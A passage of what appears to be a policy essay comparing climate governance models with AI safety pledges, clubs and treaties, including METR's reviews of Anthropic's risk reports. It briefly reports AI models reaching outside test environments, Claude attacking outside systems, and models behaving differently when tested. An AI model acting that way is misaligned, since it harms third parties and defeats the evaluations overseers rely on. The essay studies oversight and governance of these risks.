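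Kapoor and colleagues also dispute how much the tests of AI research show. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. TasteVal's problems have checkable answers, so its three-month doubling is compatible with this result.

If they are right, governments have more time to write rules about AI in hospitals, courts and schools than the speed of new releases suggests. The argument is weaker for the two catastrophic dangers. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon does not need institutions to adopt AI first. A loss of control could begin inside an AI laboratory, where staff adopt new models first and give them more work than almost anyone else does.

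Slow institutions also delay protection. If hospitals take years to adopt a useful new tool, they will probably take years to prepare for a new kind of attack, while attackers can use a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, calling resilience (society's ability to withstand harm from AI) the most neglected defence and arguing that it should become central. Their view is therefore a reason for governments to start the slow work early rather than wait.

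### Did governments fall behind or help to set the pace?

The view that technology moves fast and law lags behind leaves out how governments sped the technology up. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis by Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm, calls this view the "law-lag narrative", a term from the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff. Since at least 2017, governments had published national AI strategies, given tax breaks to AI companies and paid for research. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes. Even the stated main purpose of the EU's proposed AI Act included encouraging businesses to develop AI.

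Doezema and Frahm attribute the exclusion of general-purpose AI from the original Act partly to lobbying by large technology companies, so on their account some of what looks like institutional lag was a choice. They also object that people who talk about rules catching up with technology assume everybody already wants it, so the public never gets to debate whether governments should promote it and for what purposes.

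Many governments that promise to cut emissions also subsidise oil and gas, which closely parallels promoting AI while delaying rules for it. Promoting either industry brings immediate benefits, such as jobs and investment, so it appeals to the same politicians who put off the rules. Faster legislation would not solve this, because a government could use it to promote AI as easily as to restrain it.

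Withdrawing public money would have less effect now than it might have had earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than a thousand times what the seven institutes received. Governments still influence the pace through other decisions, such as which data centres get permits and power, and whether to tell their companies they are in a race. A government can change many of these decisions within months, which it can't do with a treaty.

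## Voluntary pledges with regular review

Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own emissions targets, report on their progress and set new targets every five years. Diplomats call this approach pledge-and-review. It is quick to join and easy to revise, so it looks well suited to a technology that changes as fast as AI. AI companies have been making similar pledges since 2023.

### How the Paris Agreement works

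The agreement has 195 parties. The United Nations' *The Paris Agreement* describes a five-year cycle, which has four steps:

1. *National targets.* Each country submits a plan called a nationally determined contribution. It decides for itself how far to cut emissions and which parts of its economy to include.
2. *Common reporting.* Every two years, countries report their emissions and progress in a shared format. Outside experts check the figures but do not judge whether the target is ambitious enough.
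3. *Global stocktake.* Governments compare the world's combined progress with the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023 with a call to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. It did not rank individual countries.
4. *Stronger pledges.* Countries use the result to prepare their next targets, which should go further than the last ones.

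Countries are legally required to submit a target and report on it, but not to meet it. If a country submits nothing, a committee can ask why and offer help but cannot impose a penalty. Any country may leave with a year's notice. The system therefore depends on governments wanting to avoid criticism and on each expecting the others to do more over time.

Governments also risk little by making pledges about the distant future. A government that announces a target for 2035 gets praise now and will probably be out of office when the target falls due. Reporting every two years helps a little, because it can show that a country is off track while the ministers responsible are still in office.

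### The record since 2015

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.6°C of warming this century if countries carry out their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Keeping every pledge would lower projected warming by only 0.2°C. The larger problem is that countries have pledged too little. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives both the global emissions cuts the pledges would produce and the cuts needed to return warming to 1.5°C by 2100 after a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C.

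| Cut in emissions compared with 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

In 2035 the gap would be 16 billion tonnes a year, or 6 billion for a path that only keeps warming below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

Many countries also file late. The latest pledges were due in February 2025, but Carbon Brief's earlier *UNEP* article reports that only 64 parties had submitted or announced one by that September. Only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030. By October 2026, about two thirds of countries had filed.

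The United States left the agreement in January 2026, for the second time. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that this would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. Five more years of global emissions at current levels would raise peak warming by about the same amount, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. The warming UNEP projects if countries fully implement their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026, even though more countries had filed pledges. The American withdrawal probably explains part of the rise, though UNEP's methods also change from year to year.

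Supporters of the agreement can point to a slowdown in emissions growth. Carbon Brief reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9% higher, a difference of roughly 5 billion tonnes. UNEP also found that solar and wind power had grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that fossil fuels had grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

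The agreement may have contributed by changing what investors expect. A company that builds a coal power station has to guess what governments will allow in 2050, and the station looks like a riskier investment when nearly every government has promised to cut emissions. If the company builds a solar farm instead, it helps make solar panels cheaper, which makes the next round of pledges easier.

Sceptics can reply that subsidies in Germany and China were already making solar panels cheaper before 2015, and that the pandemic held down emissions for part of the period. A country can also pledge what it was going to do anyway. Nobody can observe a world without the agreement, so the size of its effect is uncertain, but the record is consistent with a modest one. With 195 sets of voluntary targets in place, countries have adopted clean technology quickly where it was cheap but have not accepted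 large costs for one another's benefit.

### What AI companies promised in Seoul

The closest counterpart in AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In its announcement, the UK government stressed that the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policies, divides the terms into three outcomes: companies should manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders about how they do both.

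Each company also had to publish a safety framework that names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The framework also describes the safeguards the company will need before it develops or releases a model that crosses a threshold. The deadline was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The new climate pledges were, by coincidence, due the same day.

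According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at least ten of the original 16 companies have published a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The share of countries that have filed climate pledges is similar. But publishing a framework meets only one of the Seoul terms. The companies also promised to stay within their thresholds, and no official body is responsible for checking whether they do.

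An earlier pledge shows why someone should check whether developers keep their promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI institute this access.

### Later pledges by companies and governments

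Later summits did not add the missing review. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares them with the annual UN climate conferences and finds that the Paris AI summit of February 2025 moved away from binding agreements. The United States and Britain refused to sign even its "watery" declaration.

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models reached outside their test environments, the heads of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which created no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

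The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, including France, Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

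Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks and to build ways of shutting models down. They agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings. This would provide something like the climate agreement's common reporting, but the promise has no deadline.

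| | Who pledges | What they measure | Who reviews | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 195 parties | Greenhouse gas emissions | Technical experts, then all governments together | Questions and public criticism |
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Dangerous abilities, against each company's own thresholds | The company and any outsiders it invites | Public criticism |
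| White House Accord | Six companies | Whether safety controls work | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | The board should see that the company fixes the problem |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies | Abilities, known risks and serious incidents | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | No stated penalty |

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

Companies can revise their safety frameworks at any time, and some revisions let them lower their standards if a competitor does. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision publicly and check that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

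Anthropic had a similar provision in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version, from 2026, went further. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objected that the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also criticised a separate compliance framework, which he described as weaker and without binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed other safety decisions that had cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons.

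A reasonable argument for clauses like these is that if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back gives up its lead and prevents little harm. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. When one company relaxes its safeguards to match a rival, a third has a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

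A conditional pledge can also promise more if others act. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the European Union promised unconditionally to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The others did not do enough, so the EU kept to 20%. An AI company could similarly keep a minimum set of safeguards whatever its rivals did, and promise a longer pause if they agreed to pause too.

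Calvin's complaint describes a standard case of time inconsistency. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold requires almost no sacrifice from a company until one of its models gets close. Amodei may be right that the old rule had become unworkable, but a rule barely binds a company that is free to drop it once a model nears the threshold.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The most developed outside review in AI is METR's work on Anthropic, which published reports on the dangers of its models in February and August 2026. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), divides its case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) into eight claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. The security blog post *Anthropic's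 August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR gave its verdict in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

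How long a low rating lasts depends on the reasons for it. A rating based on good safeguards might still hold for the next model, but one based on the current model's limits may be out of date as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it asked only for minor changes and removed nothing. By then the company had started giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and had agreed that METR would publish its results.

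METR had deeper access and reached a more worrying conclusion about a different danger, AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

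Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate if racing is dangerous, but the removal means the public has to trust METR.

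Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, since some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

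METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February report that the risk was very low. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor after a critical report, and the supervisor can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish its criticism and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a government will act on it.

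### Could the Paris cycle work for AI?

Pledge-and-review works best when outsiders can add up the pledges, see whether the parties keep them, and, before the next round, criticise those that do not.

UNEP can estimate the combined effect of all climate pledges because it can convert them into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. AI has no such common unit. Anthropic's rating of "low" is a judgement about its own models, and nobody can add it to another company's rating. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risks by early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. Stanciuc reports that the Paris Call still contains no shared risk limits.

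A perfect unit for measuring risk may matter less for AI, because an average or a total can hide the main danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of a system. The combined chance is 4.9%. If one of them has a 10% chance and the other four have 0.1% each, the combined chance is 10.4%, and perfect safety at the four careful companies would reduce it only to 10%. An AI stocktake would therefore need to identify the most dangerous company, and a rough ranking would be enough to do that. But it would have to name the company, whereas the global stocktake assesses countries only as a group.

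Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in a shared assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. This kind of assessment lets one reviewer apply the same questions to several developers, but it covers only those that agree to take part.

AI pledges are harder to verify than climate pledges. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from how much coal, oil and gas it burns, even if its government hides its own figures. They need a company's permission to assess its frontier model, and METR found that even with deep access, its evidence had several plausible interpretations. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Outsiders could therefore fail to notice a broken promise, and a company that kept its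 promises could be unable to prove it.

AI pledges have an advantage over climate pledges because they can be reviewed more often. At one report every six months, Anthropic would publish ten in a single five-year climate cycle. METR has reviewed these reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and the terms of its access improved within about a year. Frequent reviews are also necessary because some AI abilities could double many times in five years.

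Under the Paris Agreement, however, each new target should be stronger than the last, and AI frameworks have no equivalent rule. Anthropic's August report lists changes since February to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may change a threshold because it was badly drawn, or because a model is about to cross it. Companies could help outsiders tell the difference by agreeing to publish their reasons and get an independent opinion before weakening a safeguard.

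Public criticism has changed what some companies do. Anthropic withdrew its claim, in a letter to Congress, that incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Such pressure works mainly on companies that present themselves as responsible and publish enough for critics to read. Google and Meta could leave the Paris Call unsigned, and critics cannot hold a company to a framework it has not published.

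Voters are unlikely to make up for this, since few will read a 186-page risk report. Journalists and rival companies may be more effective. A company that keeps an expensive promise has a strong reason to expose competitors that break theirs.

AI clearly meets only one of the four conditions, the one about repeated rounds. Pledges could still be useful where a safety measure gets cheaper as more companies adopt it, as solar power did. For instance, if several developers shared a method for monitoring agents, each would pay less to maintain it. By contrast, a pledge to stop training a model costs each company more when the model is more valuable.

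### Can voluntary pledges prepare the way for law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges often accept these limits and see the pledges as a first step. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported. Legislators can copy frameworks that companies have already written and tried, and some laws already make such frameworks compulsory. A company that keeps a burdensome promise also has a reason to support a law that binds its competitors. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law, SB 53, than the state passed.

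Governments agreed on a general climate framework in 1992 and decided within three years that it was inadequate. Perlo notes that they then negotiated binding targets at Kyoto years before a strong scientific consensus existed. When Kyoto failed to restrain global emissions, they went back to voluntary targets in Paris. For AI, Perlo recommends drafting binding agreements early, so that a text is ready if the risks become concrete.

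A voluntary pledge can also become a reason not to legislate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The accord leaves room for later laws but sets no date or trigger for them.

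In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Governments took much longer to negotiate Kyoto, so a year is more likely to produce pledges and reviews than binding limits. But governments could still agree in advance on what happens if the pledges fail, for example that independent testing becomes a legal duty in each country after two years unless every leading developer has already accepted it. Companies that wanted to avoid the law would then have a reason to cooperate early, and the plan would go ahead unless a government decided to abandon it.

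## Clubs that reward members and penalise outsiders

A government that ignores a voluntary pledge loses little except goodwill. It loses more by staying out of a club, because club members accept obligations in return for benefits that they deny to outsiders. Trade blocs and military alliances work this way. Nordhaus proposed a club for climate policy, and writers on AI have since proposed clubs that offer members access to advanced chips.

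### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and reach it through a tax, tradable permits or both. They would also charge a uniform tariff of a few percent on all imports from non-members.

Without the tariff, only very small groups hold together. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage, spread equally over ten countries. A country acting alone would set a carbon price of $2.50, a pair acting together would set $5, and all ten together would set $25. As the group grows, its price rises further above the one each member would choose alone, and a member that leaves still benefits from most of the others' cuts. In Nordhaus's simplest version of the problem, the only stable groups have two or three countries.

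Nordhaus's main model divides the world into 15 regions. Each region joins the club only if joining raises its income, after counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. He tested 44 combinations of carbon prices and tariff rates. No region joined when the tariff was zero, and a club that began with the original Kyoto members and no tariff always collapsed.

The next table gives the model's results for the United States when the carbon price is $25 and all other rich countries are members. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

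| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | 0 | +7.0 |
| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | +36.7 | +35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States would be $8.2 billion better off outside a club that has no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside one that does. Nordhaus did not model short-sighted governments but, judging by these figures, a club could influence them too. A government that completely ignored climate damage would still be $40.7 billion better off inside the club with a tariff, because the tariff affects its exporters immediately.

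A tariff of 2 or 3% was enough to make a $25 carbon price work, and a $50 price needed about 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in, because cutting emissions became much more expensive while the penalty for staying out did not grow. With full membership, the $25 price would cut emissions by 18% and the $100 price by 72%, so the club worked least well for the deep cuts that climate targets require. In *Dynamic climate clubs*, Nordhaus (2021) extended the analysis over many periods and concluded that deep cuts need both trade penalties and rapid progress in clean technology.

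### Retaliation and poorer countries

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Without that assumption, the United States could choose not to join. If outsiders' counter-tariffs cancelled its $36.7 billion trade gain from joining, and it could halve its losses as an outsider by retaliating, it would lose $1.2 billion a year inside the club and $0.8 billion outside. Nordhaus warned that a climate club could damage the open trading system, and wanted governments to adopt one only if the climate benefits were clearly worth that danger.

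The burden would also be uneven. In the combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time and South Africa 45%. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so it had to choose between expensive cuts and penalties on its exports. Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they reached middle income.

He was wary of paying countries to join, because members might never settle on how to divide the gains. If three countries agree to split $300 equally, two of them can propose taking $110 each and leaving the third with $80.

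### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful environmental club, the Montreal Protocol, rewarded some of its members. When governments signed it in 1987, a few chemical companies made the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont alone made about a quarter. The big producers could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers. American officials also estimated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than a phase-out would cost, so the United States had reason to act whatever other countries did.

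The Montreal Protocol banned members from importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later from exporting CFCs to them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to a fund that would pay developing countries' additional costs. China and India, which had held out for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992, and every country now belongs.

The effect of the trade limits is hard to separate from that of the aid and the cheap substitutes. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of existing treaties, which found that very few led countries to invest much more in a global public good than they would have anyway, and that the successful ones used outside penalties such as trade limits. So the trade limits probably helped, but enforcing a $100 carbon price with a tariff would be harder.

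Like the refrigerant industry, frontier AI has few producers. But DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, while an AI company that agrees not to train a more capable model has no equally profitable product to sell instead.

### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU already charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The charge is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. The scheme began with reporting in 2023, and the charge took effect in 2026. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 goods further down the supply chain from January 2028, as The News International's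 *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026) reports.

Nordhaus expected charges on the carbon in a country's exports to bring in few new members. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff, by contrast, would put pressure on the whole economy.

The European charge rewards one kind of climate policy abroad, carbon pricing. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid where the goods were made, so a government that sets its own price keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. In 2025 China extended its emissions trading scheme to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to set up its own scheme. Both governments also had other reasons, and China had planned for years to expand its scheme, so the charge may have affected the timing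 more than the decision.

The EU's carbon border charge has also caused resentment. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated objections from India and South Africa that Europe is imposing its carbon price on others, and renewed tension at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. According to the report, countries that could make low-carbon steel or hydrogen cheaply have an opportunity, but many of them cannot get affordable loans to build the plants.

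India opposes the European charge even though it gained from every version of Nordhaus's club. Those gains came from large emissions cuts around the world. The European charge imposes an immediate cost on Indian exporters and offers much smaller cuts in return.

### What an AI club could withhold

According to Nordhaus, a successful club can exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to its members. The benefits an AI club might withhold differ a lot in how much withholding them would harm members.

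| Benefit | Could members withhold it? | Cost to members |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, while they control the main suppliers | Lost sales, and more investment in rival suppliers |
| Rented compute | Yes, if data centres know who their customers are | Lost rent |
| Access to models | Partly, since anyone can copy an open-weight model | Lost subscriptions |
| Access to markets | Yes, for companies that sell openly | Less choice for their own consumers |
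| Safety research | Yes, if they keep it secret | More dangerous models outside the club |

Safety research is the worst thing for members to withhold as a penalty, because if an outsider loses control of a system for lack of a safety method, members may suffer too. Members could instead offer outsiders help with useful applications. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that the body enforcing the ban on chemical weapons supports its members' peaceful use of chemistry.

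Chips are the strongest incentive an AI club can offer, but members lose revenue as soon as they refuse to sell them to outsiders. In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, members instead profit from the tariffs they charge on outsiders' goods. A short-sighted government would therefore willingly enforce a climate club but be tempted to let an AI club lapse.

The penalty could work by lowering a country's chance of winning the AI race, even if the country could still compete. In the earlier illustration, winning was worth 100 to a country, sharing the technology 70 and coming second 20, and the country chose to race at a 10% risk of losing control. If a chip shortage meant that it could race and still come second, it would do better to join the club once its chance of winning fell below 72%, and chip controls might achieve that. For a government that valued sharing at only 30, the chance would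 have to fall below 17%, which would require controls with almost no gaps.

### Allied controls on chips

The United States imposed its first chip controls on China largely alone, but Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking machines in 2023. The controls also depend on cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea, according to Belfield (2024), who thought these producers took part because they shared American concerns about China and valued their alliances with the United States.

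The older forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was poorly suited to this because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the forum's control lists. A small group of allies can act faster, but each gives up sales and can see whether the others do the same. When Washington loosened its own limits on chip sales to China in January 2026, it weakened its case for asking the Dutch government to keep turning away Chinese orders.

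In December 2025 the United States also launched Pax Silica, a partnership with Japan, South Korea, Britain and several other countries to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Its purpose is to make members less dependent on unreliable suppliers. It does not require members to test their models for dangerous abilities.

None of these arrangements offers China a way to regain access by making its AI safer. Nordhaus's tariff, by contrast, would end as soon as a country adopted the carbon price. A club that excludes a rival to win encourages that rival to build its own chips without giving it a reason to accept inspections. Such a club reduces the danger only if its members use their lead to be more careful.

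### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have drafted a club that would have China as a founder. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe. Its main terms are:

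- *Members.* The United States and China form an executive council. New measures need the agreement of both, and either can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Other countries can join the treaty, and the council may expand.
- *Limits.* Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which several governments now apply extra scrutiny. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members also restrict research that would make training much cheaper.
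- *Verification.* Within 120 days, members move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a declared site, where inspectors monitor how its owners use it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.
- *Outsiders.* Members normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. They could also stop outsiders from renting compute or using members' models.

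Members could still buy chips and run existing models, and the technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain that the restrictions on research are needed because a limit on computing alone would soon allow dangerous models. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

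A member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the whole executive council has to approve it, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this weakness in its verification rules by having both countries use their own intelligence agencies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. A blocked inspection would also be a warning sign.

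If an outsider tried to build superintelligence despite the export controls, members would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that no government is ready to sign it, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

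### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

Belfield's plan would let the most advanced AI continue under supervision. It has three international parts, which governments could build over years or decades.

An agency modelled on the IAEA would set safety standards, check that countries followed them and help share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. A country that failed could regain access by meeting the standards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile would not protect such a country for long.

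The third part is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for the largest training runs together. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States leads. If a trial worked, the project could get first claim on the best chips and gradually absorb its members' separate efforts. Belfield argues that a secure lead would give the project time for careful testing. Belfield also argues that the project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because a secret attack is harder to plan with allies and companies involved.

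Rivals that accept limits can join the chip treaty but not the joint project. Belfield thinks including China in the project would create an unacceptable risk of espionage, and expects even the agency to begin without China. This makes the treaty less attractive to China, which would be opening its data centres to inspectors while a project it could not join got the best chips first. Belfield suggests the project could share some of its test results with China and perhaps accept inspections in return.

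Other countries might object too. Belfield acknowledges that the treaty could seem as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows some countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, might resent losing access to chips they can afford.

### If China or the United States stays outside

MIRI's treaty would not last long without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. Members would still refuse to sell China chips, but the United States would give up its lead while China kept the computing power it already had.

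Without the United States, the treaty would be weaker still. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and China could not pressure them by withholding its chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do more harm by withholding their exports, but they are unlikely to side with China against a country they rely on for defence.

The club's penalties become effective once both founders, the United States and China, are members. Scher and colleagues think a pact covering only those two would fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. But together the two could deny almost any other country the chips it needed, so most countries would do better to join. The treaty could therefore survive most refusals, but not one by the United States or China, which have the most to give up.

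Belfield's plan could continue without China, because its members would still gain from common standards and access to chips. But its rules would be hard to tighten. America's lead over China in models is a matter of months, and a safety requirement that delayed members by longer than that could put China ahead. Members would face pressure to drop the requirement, unless chip controls had lengthened the lead by then.

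If the United States stayed out, the agency could still inspect data centres in Europe and Asia, but the chip treaty would lose Nvidia. Belfield considers a joint project by the other allies, with Dutch machines, East Asian factories, British and Canadian researchers and cheap French and Scandinavian electricity. He doubts that the East Asian countries would go through with it, because they depend on American protection from China. The possibility might still help them bargain for a better place in an American-led project.

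Short-termism makes American membership harder to secure. A country that imports its chips would benefit from either club as soon as it joined, so even a government that cared only about the next election might sign. China could regain access to foreign chips, although under MIRI's treaty it could not use them to train stronger models. The United States already has the chips, and would have to give up sales, freedom of action or its lead years before it became any safer. Other countries would need something to offer or withhold in the meantime, and access to their markets is the most useful thing they have. If the EU, Japan and India together refused to admit frontier models that had not passed independent tests, American companies would lose revenue in the same quarter, but so would European, Japanese and Indian businesses that depended on those models.

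## Binding targets and duties in law

A country can regulate companies that sell within its borders without a treaty. It can make a statutory commitment, which is a target or duty written into law that binds later governments. But companies know that those governments can repeal or postpone it.

### When companies expect the government to back down

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used houses on a flood plain to illustrate the difficulty. A government would rather nobody built there, but if people do, it is better off protecting them with dams and levees than letting the houses flood. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. A law against building on the plain would help, but an announcement that the government will build no levees would not, because nobody would believe it.

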